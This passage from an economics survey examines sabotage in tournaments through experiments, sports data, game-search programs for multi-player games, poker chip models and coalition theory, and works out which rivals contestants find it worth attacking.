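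Raising the total wage without changing the prize gap made agents work harder, apparently to return the principal's generosity, but did not reduce sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch observe that working harder both repays the principal and improves an agent's chance of winning, while holding back on sabotage repays the principal but lowers that chance.

The instructions in the basic version avoided loaded terms and asked agents to choose "two numbers A and B". When they used the words "employer", "employee" and "sabotage" instead, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1, though the difference was only weakly significant. It fell further, to 4.4, when all four members of a group could exchange messages. Principals in these groups chose equal pay in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% in the basic version, and agents responded with more effort. But the benefits of communication disappeared in the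 last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

The principals seem to have understood the danger of sabotage. Because they paid no part of the agents' effort costs, their best contract in the model has the widest prize gap and the lower wage, even when sabotage is possible. In another version, where agents could not sabotage each other, principals chose that contract more often than any other and held tournaments about 85% of the time. In the basic version, where sabotage was possible, they held tournaments 59% of the time, and that contract was no longer the most common choice.

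Other experiments also link wider prize gaps to more sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe one by Falk, Fehr and Huffman in which two agents each decided whether to destroy everything the other had produced. Agents chose sabotage less often when the prize gap was small, and principals responded by choosing smaller gaps. Amegashie lists Vandegrift and Yavas's *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (2010) among the studies in which wider gaps led to more sabotage. That experiment used a real task and also found that participants chose sabotage less often when they faced the same opponent repeatedly than when they met new ones. In an earlier experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch's *How many winners are good to have?* (2008), the number of contestants had virtually no effect on behaviour, which is consistent with a setting where sabotage affects every rival at once.

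### When rivals judge each other's work

In most of these experiments, participants choose numbers that stand for effort and damage. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) instead studied real work and a subtler kind of sabotage. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour preparing letters for their economics department, printing them and addressing the envelopes by hand. Each student then counted the envelopes each of the other seven had finished and rated the quality of one of them on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor and a US Postal Service letter carrier did the same. The letter carrier had no stake in the result, and the carrier's figures served as the standard of accuracy.

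Under the piece rate, students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the most productive student in the group also received $25, and only the supervisor's assessment counted. In the tournament with sabotage, pay and the bonus also depended on peers' assessments. A student could therefore improve their chances of winning the bonus by underrating rivals, which took no effort and destroyed nothing.

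| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament | Tournament with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality, letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality, peers | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output when peers had no say in who received it. The $25 produced about nine more quality-adjusted envelopes across a group of eight, so each extra envelope cost roughly $2.70 on top of the piece rate. When peers did have a say, output was lower than with no bonus. Peers also credited each other with about two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did. Fewer than half of their counts were accurate, compared with almost 80% under the piece rate, and in nine cases a student reported that a rival had completed no envelopes.

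This sabotage destroyed no envelopes, so the fall in output must have come from the students' own work. Carpenter and colleagues attribute it to fear of sabotage. Only 60% of students in the tournament with sabotage expected their peers to report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. The negative effect of the sabotage treatment disappears once the analysis controls for this expectation. The result is some evidence for this explanation, but the students reported their expectations after the work and the counting. Working carelessly or cheating rivals may have made some of them more suspicious, so their expectations may partly be a result of their behaviour.

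If the explanation is right, the worked example understates the harm. Its workers put in the same effort at a given prize gap whether or not they expect sabotage, because losing equal amounts of output doesn't change what either gains from more effort. The students, however, seem to have decided that careful work was pointless if their rivals would misreport it.

### Three points for a win

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian employees and found them less willing to help colleagues where promotion incentives were strong. Dutcher (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, cites a similar finding by Brown and Heywood from a survey of finance employees. Refusing to help puts a rival at a disadvantage, much as sabotage does. But the survey questions are sensitive, and Harbring and Irlenbusch warn that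 company culture or personal sympathies could affect the answers.

Football offers a sharper test because the rules change on a known date. In the 1995–96 season, the Spanish league began to award three points for a win instead of two, while a draw still earned one point and a defeat none. The gap between winning and drawing therefore doubled, and the gap between drawing and losing stayed the same. This gave a level team more to gain from scoring and a leading team more to lose if its opponent equalised.

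Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared how teams played before and after the change. To separate its effect from other trends in the game, they used the same teams' matches in another competition at the time, where the rewards had not changed. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that teams began to field more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and that they committed more fouls. In the study, attackers represent productive effort, while defenders and fouls represent sabotage. Carpenter and colleagues add that the two effects offset each other, so the extra point for a win led to no net change in goals scored.

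Corral and colleagues compared the seasons before and after the rule change and found that teams in a winning position became more likely to have a player sent off. This result is more telling because the new rule increased the value of stopping an opponent most for teams that were ahead. Counting defenders as saboteurs is less convincing, because stopping the other team from scoring is half of football, and a contest between two sides has no clear line between playing well and making the opponent play badly. Fouls are better evidence, since referees punish them with free kicks and dismissals.

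### Sabotage without a cash prize

Lazear's remedy assumes that the pay gap is the only reward for winning. With equal pay, the model predicts neither effort nor sabotage. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) tested this. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, participants worked on a real task for a fixed wage. Some received no information about their relative performance, some learned their rank, and some learned their rank and could also spend resources to impair others' performance.

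People worked in every version, and they performed significantly better when they knew their rank. When they could also sabotage each other, some paid to lower the others' standing even though they could not earn money by doing so. Performance was worse than with feedback alone, partly because of the damage itself and partly because participants who expected sabotage made less effort. Sabotage was therefore harmful even when only rank was at stake, as Carpenter and colleagues found it to be in a contest for $25.

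The other experiments show traces of the same behaviour. In the basic version of Harbring and Irlenbusch's game, agents with equal pay still chose an average of 5.7 units of sabotage, although it cost them money and could not win them anything. In the envelope tournament where only the supervisor's assessment counted, students still credited their rivals with almost one envelope too few, nearly half the shortfall in the version where under-reporting was profitable, although this result was only marginally significant.

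The model can account for this by counting rank as part of the prize. If coming first is worth 2 to each worker in the earlier example, equal pay still leaves them with a gap of 2, and they choose an effort of 0.2 and sabotage of 0.05. The firm would then reach the best total gap of 6 with a pay gap of only 4. But the experiments can't show whether people wanted a higher place for themselves or enjoyed bringing others down, and the model covers only the first motive.

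Unequal prizes may also cause some of the ill feeling, even without competition. Dutcher describes an experiment by Buser and Dreber in which people cooperated less after competing with one another, and about as little when the experimenters had awarded the prize at random. Unequal prizes can't explain the results of Charness and colleagues, who paid every participant the same fixed wage. A firm could remove the motive they found by keeping the ranking secret, but it would lose the improvement in performance that came from telling people where they stood.

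## Which rival is worth attacking

When all rivals are equally strong, an attacker has no reason to prefer one target to another. When their strengths differ, the same attack can be worth several times as much against one rival as against another, and the prize schedule determines which rival is the better target.

### The targeting rule

Suppose a player's score is its skill plus some luck, and an attack slightly lowers one rival's score. The attacker gains a place only by overtaking that rival, so the two must have been almost level. If the victim drops behind some other player instead, the attacker stays where it was. An attacker that does overtake moves from place k + 1 to place k and gains v(k) − v(k+1). A small hit on rival j is therefore worth the sum, over every pair of adjacent places, of

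[v(k) − v(k+1)] × t(k, j),

where t(k, j) is the likelihood that the attacker and j are tied for places k and k + 1. (Strictly, t is a probability density, like g(0) in the tournament model.)

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan have a 50%, 25%, 16.7% and 8.3% chance of finishing first, and Cat is considering an attack. The table shows how likely she is to be level with each rival at each point in the ranking. In this example, luck follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that keeps the arithmetic simple, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

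| Cat's rival | Level for first and second | Level for second and third | Level for third and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.024 |
| Ben | 0.042 | 0.133 | 0.065 |
| Dan | 0.014 | 0.052 | 0.156 |

Under winner-take-all, only the gap between first and second place has any value, so only the first column matters. Cat should attack Ann, the leader. Taking a tenth of a point off Ann's score raises Cat's chance of winning by 0.8 percentage points, twice as much as the same reduction in Ben's score and six times as much as in Dan's. Under the single-loser schedule, only the last column matters, and Dan, the weakest player, is the best target by a wide margin.

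Under the equal-step schedule, each gap is worth a third, so a hit is worth a third of the row's total: 0.063 for Ann, 0.080 for Ben and 0.074 for Dan. Cat should attack Ben, the rival closest to her in strength. But hitting Ann is worth nearly four-fifths as much, so this schedule gives Cat little reason to single anyone out.

The rule also applies to uneven schedules. A 10-dan player on Tenhou has gaps of 30, 30 and 180 points between places. If Cat had that schedule, a hit on Dan would be worth more than three times as much as a hit on Ann.

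### Why the ablest contestant attracts the attacks

Most research on sabotage assumes a single winner's prize. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proved that the strongest rival is then the best target under fairly general conditions. Overtaking a rival wins the prize only if the attacker also beats everybody else. In the four-player example, edging past Dan puts Cat in first place only about 6% of the time, because somebody else is usually ahead of them both, compared with about 44% for edging past Ann. Cat is level with rivals of her own standard more often than with Ann, which is a reason to attack them instead. Münster shows that the greater chance of winning after overtaking the strongest rival outweighs this as long as the distribution of luck is log-concave, a technical condition that most commonly used distributions meet.

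Everyone in the contest reasons like this, so the leader takes damage from every rival. Münster's starkest result is that all contestants must have the same chance of winning if each sabotages every rival, damage is proportional to sabotage, and a saboteur's costs depend only on the total amount of sabotage. If their chances differed, a saboteur could do better at no extra cost by moving a little sabotage from a weaker rival to a stronger one.

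In one example, two strong contestants compete with a weak one, for whom effort and sabotage both cost twice as much. The prize is 3, and costs rise with the square of effort and of sabotage. With the amount of luck assumed here, an extra unit of output is worth 1 to the contestant who produces it.

| | Each strong contestant | Weak contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Productive effort | 1 | 0.5 |
| Damage suffered | 0.583 | 0.083 |
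| Output that remains | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cost of effort and sabotage | 0.625 | 0.313 |
| Expected payoff | 0.375 | 0.688 |

The strong contestants produce twice as much as the weak one but lose more than half of it to sabotage, so they all end up level. In this line-up, the contestants can end up fully equal as long as the weak contestant's costs are no more than 2.5 times the others'. Above that ratio, nobody sabotages the weak contestant, and the strong keep some of their advantage.

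The weak contestant also has the higher expected payoff, because it spends half as much for the same chance of winning. If all three could earn 0.5 elsewhere, only the weak one would gain by entering this contest. Münster concludes that the most able candidates may stay away and that the firm may be certain to promote one of the least able. This conclusion is less robust than the targeting result, because greater ability does raise a contestant's payoff if the cost of effort rises steeply enough. A firm can also keep its best candidates by paying everyone a fee to take part, although weaker candidates then receive more than they needed.

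Economists disagree about whether sabotage can make an abler contestant less likely to win than a weaker one. In Münster's model, attacks by the others can wipe out a stronger contestant's lead but cannot turn it into a deficit. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, found that the abler contestant may have the lower chance of winning. Münster explains that in his model every attack does its full damage, however many others the victim has suffered, while in Chen's each further attack on the same person does less. Chen's contestants also differ in their talent for sabotage, and the heaviest attacks fall on those whose relative strength is in production. A good worker who is an even better saboteur can therefore avoid the heaviest attacks.

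### Using prizes to redirect attacks

An organiser can protect the best contestants by changing the prize schedule, because the choice of target depends on the gaps between prizes. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Yumoto (2003) in which everyone except the last-placed contestant wins a prize. Contestants then attack the weakest, so the most able have no reason to stay out of the contest. If the contest has several rounds, everyone also has a reason to work hard at the start, because those who fall behind become the targets.

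*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) analyses the schedules in between for three contestants. With three places, there are two gaps in reward, one between first and second and one between second and third. A contestant does best to sabotage the stronger of its two opponents if only the top gap is positive, and the weaker if only the bottom gap is positive. When both are positive, the choice also depends on the distribution of luck. If the two gaps are equal, the paper's formula depends only on how often the attacker finishes level with each opponent, as in the equal-step example above.

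If the gap between the second and last prizes is large enough, and some further conditions on luck and costs hold, the model has an equilibrium in which each contestant sabotages only the less able of its two opponents. The two better contestants both attack the weakest, the weakest attacks the middle one, and nobody attacks the best. The best contestant also works hardest, so the ranking is informative again. A firm that wants to identify its best worker might therefore do well to punish last place, although sabotage would continue and the harm would be concentrated on the weakest worker.

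### The three-way duel

In a contest for promotion, people can vary how much they damage one another. Shubik (1954) studied a harsher case, a three-person duel, sometimes called a truel. Suppose Ann hits her target 80% of the time, Ben 70% and Cat 50%. All three fire at once, each at the stronger opponent, so Ann shoots at Ben, while Ben and Cat both shoot at Ann.

Ann survives the first round only if Ben and Cat both miss, which happens 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). Ben survives if Ann misses, which happens 20% of the time. Nobody shoots at Cat in that round, so she always survives it. If they continue like this until at most one person is left, Cat is the sole survivor 75% of the time, Ben 7% and Ann 5%. In the remaining 13%, the last two kill each other.

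The less skilled a player is, the better they do. In Münster's model, the attackers would have eased off once Ann was no stronger than the others, but here they can't adjust how much damage a bullet does.

But shooting at the strongest opponent is not always best. Cat is already aiming at Ann, so Ben can leave Ann to her and shoot at Cat, which raises his chance of being the sole survivor from 7% to nearly 10%. Once he does this, none of the three can do better by choosing another target. Ann is then the sole survivor 36% of the time, Cat 14% and Ben 10%, and nobody survives in the other 40%. So Ann, the best shot, is in serious trouble only if both opponents shoot at her, while Cat, the worst shot, needs both of hers to aim elsewhere to do well.

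### Programs that search several moves ahead

Programs that play board and card games face the same choice of target when they search ahead. In chess, a program can assume that its opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. With three or more players, the program needs a different assumption about what each opponent is trying to do.

The oldest answer is max-n, which Luckhardt and Irani published in 1986. The program gives each position at the end of its search a score for every player, then works backwards, assuming that each player chooses the move that maximises its own score. The paranoid assumption, which Sturtevant and Korf examined in 2000, is that all the opponents are trying to minimise the program's score. This effectively makes the game a two-player one, so the program can use the standard shortcuts from chess to skip hopeless lines and search deeper. However,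 the assumption is very pessimistic, because opponents mostly pursue their own interests.

*Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games* (Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, 2009) added a third way of searching, called directed offensive. On its own turns, the program chooses the move that leaves one target player worst off, while assuming that the others play for themselves. The table shows how the three approaches can lead to three different moves. Ann moves first and Ben replies. Each entry gives the scores of Ann, Ben and Cat, in that order.

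| Ann's move | If Ben makes the reply that is better for him | If Ben makes the other reply |
|---|---|---|
| X | 7, 5, 14 | 1, 4, 15 |
| Y | 5, 6, 13 | 4, 3, 14 |
| Z | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 9 |

Under max-n, Ann expects Ben to choose his better reply each time, so she plays X for a score of 7. Under the paranoid assumption, she expects X to leave her with 1, so she plays Y, which guarantees her 4. If she is targeting Cat, she plays Z. She scores three points fewer than with X, but Cat's score drops from 14 to 6, which puts all three players back in contention.

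The program MP-Mix switches between three strategies. Before each move, it estimates every player's standing and calculates how far the leader is ahead of the second-placed player. If the program itself leads by more than a set margin, it uses the paranoid strategy, because the others now have good reason to attack it. If another player leads by more than a separate margin, it targets that player. Otherwise, it uses max-n.

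In tests on the card game Hearts and the board game Risk, MP-Mix did better under most conditions than programs that kept to one strategy. The size of its advantage was related to opponent impact, Zuckerman and colleagues' measure of how much players can limit one another's scores.

If max-n could search to the end of the game and scored outcomes only by whether it won, it would attack the leader whenever this improved its chance of winning, so it would not need a special rule for leaders. But practical programs stop after a few moves and score the position by something like territory or points. In the table, X gives Ann the most points but leaves her seven behind Cat. The switching rule compensates for the fact that such a score doesn't show when a rival's lead is about to become decisive.

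### Hiding strength and hiding scores

If leading attracts attacks, a player may prefer not to lead too early. Gürtler and Münster's model of contests with more than one round, in *Sabotage in dynamischen Turnieren* (2009), predicts that when all players start level, nobody does productive work or sabotages anyone in the first round. In Ishida's two-period model, in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (2006), low-ability workers gain the most from sabotage when they face high-ability rivals, so anyone who reveals high ability in the first period risks becoming a target in the second. Ishida compares this to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because their employer would respond to good results by demanding more.

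Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that if people also suffer emotionally from being sabotaged, they may help their rivals in the early rounds, or even damage their own work, to avoid standing out. This makes sense only if nobody can build a lead too large to overcome before the final round. A player who could build one would have good reason to, since rivals gain nothing by attacking a certain winner.

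An organiser can weaken the incentive to attack by keeping interim scores secret. In the four-player example, suppose Cat knows that her three rivals differ but can't tell which is which. Under winner-take-all, a hit on a rival picked at random is worth 0.046 to her, compared with 0.083 for a hit on Ann. Secrecy removes almost half of the incentive, and Ann gets a third of Cat's attacks rather than all of them.

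Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, tested this remedy in laboratory contests between three people. Players who led going into the final round were sabotaged more than the others, and the prospect of this discouraged work in earlier rounds. Concealing the interim results increased productive effort in those rounds. The experiment is direct evidence of both the problem and the remedy, because each participant could choose which of two rivals to sabotage.

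Contestants' abilities are hard to keep secret in practice. People who compete repeatedly learn who won last time, and colleagues who work side by side can judge one another without seeing the results. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest occasionally bringing in new contestants of unknown ability. Münster favours separating contestants, because people who rarely work together are less likely to know who their strongest rival is.

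### Who gets attacked in practice

The largest body of evidence on which rivals people target comes from Threadless, a website where members submit designs to a contest and rate one another's entries. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings of more than 150,000 entries by 75,000 people over ten years. Members did not enter every contest, so the researchers could compare the ratings people gave as competitors with those they gave when they had nothing to win.

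Less skilled members promoted their own entries but did not mark down others. As members became more skilled, they shifted to marking down their closest competitors, who were other highly skilled members, and they were lenient towards people who posed no threat. Two changes in the site's rules and incentives helped the researchers rule out innocent explanations. This pattern is close to what the targeting rule predicts for a winner-take-all contest. (Low ratings also do more damage to good entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, a zero takes 0.8 away from an entry that deserves 0.8 but only 0.3 from one that deserves 0.3.)

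Contrary to what Münster feared, highly skilled members who had been marked down were more likely to enter later contests, while less skilled victims were less likely to. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong competitors find the rivalry engaging. But members of a design community may enjoy competing more than candidates for a promotion do, so the result doesn't show that able people would put up with sabotage at work.

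A smaller piece of evidence comes from birds. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a study by Madden (2001) in which bowers artificially decorated with an unusually large number of berries suffered more destruction. The extra berries made the owner look more successful without making him any stronger, so the attackers seem to have responded to the apparent threat.

Most of the sports evidence comes from contests between two sides, where nobody can choose a target. In judo, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) counted shido, the penalties that referees give for offences such as bending back an opponent's finger or fighting too defensively. The 2009 rule change reduced the first shido from a small score for the opponent to a warning.

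| | 2007 championships | 2009 championships |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty in a bout | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Average penalties per fighter in a bout | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to first penalty, if any | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Bouts decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Fighters committed more offences against higher-ranked opponents, with a modest correlation of 0.15 between penalties and the opponent's ability. Lower-ranked fighters committed slightly more offences, but the correlation between penalties and the fighter's own ability was tiny, at −0.04. The rule change affected fighters of all standards about equally.

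These results don't test the targeting rule, since a judoka can foul only their opponent. A study of German professional football by Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013), which Chowdhury and Gürtler summarise, offers an explanation that applies to contests between two sides. Weaker competitors gain less from productive effort, so if effort and sabotage are substitutes, they turn to sabotage. The stronger side then suffers more of it, and the football data fitted this prediction. In judo, a simpler reason may be that a strong opponent attacks more often, which gives the defender more attacks to break up illegally.

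Horse races have many runners, so jockeys can choose which rival to impede. Brown and Chowdhury (2014) compared ordinary British races with handicapped ones, in which higher-ranked horses carry extra weight. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the handicap made the top-ranked horse less likely to win, as intended, but it also led to more interference, such as jockeys bumping another horse or blocking its path. The targeting rule plausibly explains this, because evenly matched runners are more often nearly level, and a small nudge is then more likely to change who wins. Similarly, referees in Spanish football generally sent off fewer players when the goal difference was larger.

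### When a weaker rival is the better target

The table of near-ties measures what a hit is worth but not how hard it is to land. Under winner-take-all, Cat gains six times as much from a hit on Ann as from the same hit on Dan. If she could do more than six times as much damage to Dan for the same effort, she should attack him instead. Münster calls rivals who are easy to damage "easy victims" and gives the example of new employees, who depend on colleagues for information. In his model, a contestant who is easier to sabotage is less likely to win. He connects this with psychological research on bullying at work. Some studies describe the victims as unusually conscientious high achievers, and others describe them as unassertive people who handle conflict badly. The high achievers would be dangerous rivals, and the unassertive people would be easy victims.

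Gürtler and Münster found that when players differ in strength, sabotage in the first round may concentrate on a weak player. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that the aim is to eliminate that player early, which leaves fewer rivals for the later rounds.

In a knockout tournament, the strongest player may be the saboteur rather than the victim. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models two semi-finals, in which the strongest player faces the third strongest and the second strongest faces the weakest. Before the semi-finals, each player can put effort into helping someone in the other match. If the strongest player's advantage over the second is at least as large as the second's over the third, there is an equilibrium in which only the strongest player does this. To protect its lead, it helps the weakest player so much that its most dangerous rival, the second strongest,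 becomes more likely than not to lose in the semi-final. The weakest player has no reason to interfere in the other match, because it expects to gain nothing from the final whoever it meets there.

In contests between teams, weaker opponents can also be the better targets. Gürtler's *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments* showed that sabotaging a weaker member of a team always lowers the team's performance more than sabotaging a stronger one, so all the sabotage in his model falls on the weaker members of the opposing team. One reason is diminishing returns to effort. Suppose each member contributes the square root of their effort to the team's result, and an attack cancels one unit of effort. A member who puts in four units then contributes 1.73 instead of 2, a loss of 0.27, while a member who puts in one unit contributes nothing, a loss of 1.

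## Why attacks help other rivals, and when rivals attack together

A player with a good target may still have too little reason to attack. If Ann is leading, Cat gains if Ann falls, but so do Ben and Dan, and Cat may prefer to let one of them take the risk. If all three wait for someone else to attack, Ann is safe unless they find a way to act together.

### Konrad's free-rider argument

In the lobbying contests that Konrad studied, an interest group can spend money promoting its own proposal or discrediting a particular competitor's. Promotion improves the group's position against every other group, while discrediting a competitor's proposal improves it only against that competitor. The remaining groups also benefit from the attack without paying for it, so each group would rather free-ride on somebody else's attack. Amegashie notes that Konrad called this the dispersion effect of sabotage.

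The sales contest with a $1,000 prize shows how quickly free-riding can set in. Suppose the contestants are equally strong, any of Ann's rivals can knock her out for $50, and a second attack on her would achieve nothing more. The rivals decide at the same time, without talking to one another. The table shows the case where every rival attacks with the same probability and none could do better by changing their own.

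| Contestants | Gain to each of Ann's rivals | Chance that each attacks | Chance that nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | $167 | 70% | 9% |
| 4 | $83 | 23% | 46% |
| 5 | $50 | 0% | 100% |

With four contestants, an attacker is left with $33 after paying the $50. A rival who waits gets the full $83 if either of the other two attacks, which happens 40% of the time, so waiting is also worth $33 on average. Nobody attacks nearly half the time, although each of the three potential attackers would gain by attacking alone.

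If the attack cost $100, none of the three would attack alone, because each would gain only $83. Together they would gain $250, so if they could agree to split the cost, each would pay $33 and come out $50 ahead. Free-riding therefore protects the victim only as long as the others can't agree to share the cost.

Konrad's conclusion that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon can mean that sabotage shrinks as the field grows or that it disappears. In Konrad's model and one of Amegashie's, it disappears once there are enough contestants. Whether this happens depends on the cost of the first small act of sabotage. If a unit of damage to one rival always costs a tenth as much as a unit of effort, then among equal players, someone with more than ten rivals does better to put everything into effort. But if costs rise with the square of sabotage, as in the earlier tournament examples, the first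 small act costs almost nothing, so even a contestant in a huge field will do a little.

In Amegashie's model, players can first spend resources to raise a rival's cost of effort, and then they compete. The equations have no general solution for contests with more players, so he simulated those numerically. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that players in large simulated contests spent nothing on sabotage.

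If this argument is right, an organiser could reduce sabotage by admitting more contestants. In lobbying contests without sabotage, extra contestants normally raise total spending. As Amegashie explains, Konrad showed that this need not hold when sabotage is possible, because each player has less reason to spend money on damaging rivals when there are more of them. For promotions, Chen (2005) similarly proposed considering outside candidates if the internal ones perform poorly. An employee can outperform an outsider but can't easily sabotage one, so effort becomes more valuable relative to sabotage.

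### Contest size in practice

There is little evidence on whether sabotage declines as contests grow. Harbring and Irlenbusch found that size had virtually no effect, but this doesn't count against Konrad. Sabotage in their study damaged every rival at once, so no one could free-ride on another's attack, and their own model predicted that size would make no difference.

*Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) reports a later experiment with groups of three or five people. Each member entered the contest with a probability of either 25% or 75%, so the number of contestants varied. Participants could spend money on raising their own performance or on lowering everyone else's. The organisers also gave money to charity in proportion to the group's performance, so sabotage destroyed something of value.

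In one part of the experiment, participants said what they would do for each possible number of contestants. They chose less sabotage when there were more contestants, as the theory predicted. But they chose more sabotage than predicted with three, four or five contestants, so Stäbler argues that sabotage is not necessarily limited to contests with few contestants.

This is weaker evidence against Konrad than it sounds. Sabotage again affected all opponents, so the experiment doesn't test free-riding. Effort also fell as the number of contestants rose, and players in this type of contest tend to invest less of everything in a larger field. For example, without sabotage, if a player's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, each of n equal players spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, or 25% with two players and 16% with five. Stäbler suggests that the extra sabotage may come from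 spite or from a desire to win that grows with the number of competitors.

The experiment also compared announcing the number of contestants with concealing it. Concealment left average effort and sabotage almost unchanged, but it improved the group's performance when a participant had at least a 6% chance of being the only contestant. Participants who were alone worked hard because they didn't know they were alone, and no one could sabotage them.

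The Threadless ratings provide some evidence on targeted damage. *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019) found more sabotage in the site's larger contests. Members can mark down many rivals there with very little effort. Suppose ten contestants start with equal scores and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total. Halving one rival's score raises the attacker's chance from 10% to 10.5%. If the attacker has already halved eight rivals' scores, halving the ninth's raises it from 16.7% to 18.2%. The attacker gains more from each attack than from the last because fewer undamaged rivals remain to share the benefit. In the paper's model, a contestant who sabotages one of several equally able rivals therefore sabotages them all.

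Sabotage was still uncommon on the site overall, and contestants promoted their own entries much more often. Riedl and colleagues estimate that sabotage and self-promotion together may have changed the winner in up to 12% of contests, and in 25% of close ones. The comparison is not conclusive, because larger contests may have differed from smaller ones in other ways, but it suggests that Konrad's argument is strongest when every attack takes effort. A direct test would have to vary the number of contestants while limiting each attack to one rival, which none of these studies did.

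### Staying out of a poker hand

In a poker tournament, prizes depend on the order in which players run out of chips. A standard formula, the Independent Chip Model, converts chips into expected prize money, so we can calculate what a fight is worth to a player who stays out of it. The model assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips. For each possible winner, it then divides the chance of finishing second among the other players in proportion to their chips.

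Suppose Ann has 5,000 chips, Ben has 3,000 and Cat has 2,000, and the prizes are 50, 30 and 20. Ann finishes first 50% of the time. Ben finishes first 30% of the time, and Ann comes second in 5/7 of those cases because she has 5,000 of the 7,000 chips that aren't Ben's. Cat finishes first 20% of the time, and Ann comes second in 5/8 of those cases. Her chance of second place is therefore 33.9%, which leaves 16.1% for third. Her expected prize is 0.5 × 50 + 0.339 × 30 + 0.161 × 20 = 38.39.

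Ben and Cat now play an all-in hand for 2,000 chips each, which is everything Cat has, and each is equally likely to win.

| | Expected prize before | If Ben wins | If Cat wins | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 38.39 | 40.00 | 38.89 | 39.44 | +1.05 |
| Ben | 32.75 | 40.00 | 24.67 | 32.33 | −0.42 |
| Cat | 28.86 | 20.00 | 36.44 | 28.22 | −0.63 |

Ann gains whether Ben or Cat wins the hand, and her gain comes at their expense. To break even, Ben would need to win at least 52.7% of the time and Cat at least 53.9%. Their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is making a mistake by playing.

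Ann's gain depends on the prize schedule. If the winner received the entire prize pool of 100, she would gain nothing, because the chips would only move between Ben and Cat. With equally spaced prizes of 66.7, 33.3 and 0, she would gain 3.51 on average. With prizes of 50, 50 and 0, she would gain 5.26, since the fight may eliminate Cat and guarantee Ann a prize. The winner-take-all result also depends on the poker hand destroying no chips, whereas fighters in a battle royale use up health and ammunition. If the hand had destroyed 1,000 chips, Ann's share would have risen from 50% to 55.6%, and she would have gained under winner-take-all too.

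The model leaves out differences in skill and the compulsory bets that shrink a small stack. Because of those bets, Cat can't wait for ever, so a slightly unfavourable fight may be her best option. But the calculation still explains why a player in a comfortable position would often rather let others fight.

Poker tournaments also allow joint attacks. When one player has bet everything and two opponents have called, the opponents often stop betting against each other. Neither drives the other out of the hand, so the all-in player has to beat both. If all hands are equally good, that player's chance of survival falls from 1/2 against one opponent to 1/3 against two. Tournament rules forbid players from agreeing to do this, but the opponents hardly need an agreement, because both gain if the all-in player is eliminated.

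### Coalitions in three-player games

Von Neumann and Morgenstern centred their theory of three-player zero-sum games on coalitions in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In their simplest example, Ann, Ben and Cat each secretly name one of the others. If two name each other, they each receive 1/2 and the third loses 1. Otherwise nobody gains or loses. When a pair forms, the rewards are the same, apart from scale, as those of a single-loser schedule with the average prize subtracted.

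The result of this game depends entirely on who pairs up, not on skill. A pact between Ann and Ben is easy to keep, because if Ann expects Ben to name her, she can't do better than 1/2 by naming Cat instead.

The pact becomes fragile if players can bargain over how to divide their winnings. Suppose Ann and Ben plan to take 0.5 each. Cat, who stands to lose 1, can offer Ann 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both Ann and Cat. Ben would then lose 1, so he can offer Cat an equal split. This can go on indefinitely because any pair can take 1 from the third player, but the three rewards always add up to zero, so under any division at least one pair gets less than it could take for itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's main solution was therefore a set of three outcomes, one for each possible pair, and their theory doesn't predict which pair will form.

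A coalition can also reduce sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Brown and Chiang (2008) in which the contestants in Lazear's tournament can form coalitions whose chance of winning depends on their size. If size helps enough, some contestants form a coalition and total sabotage falls. If it helps only a little, everyone joins one coalition and sabotage stops. Chowdhury and Gürtler doubt that this would work in sports or workplaces, where the organiser usually wants people to compete.

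### When allies are tempted to hold back

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's example, allies only have to agree on whom to name. An attack usually requires more, because each ally has to take a risk that the other could avoid. Suppose Ann has a 50% chance of winning, and Ben and Cat have 25% each. An attack on Ann takes 12 percentage points from her and gives Ben and Cat 6 each. It also exposes the attacker, who loses 8 points, 4 to each of the other two players.

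| Who attacks Ann | Ann's chance | Ben's chance | Cat's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Ben only | 42% | 23% | 35% |
| Cat only | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Ben and Cat | 34% | 33% | 33% |

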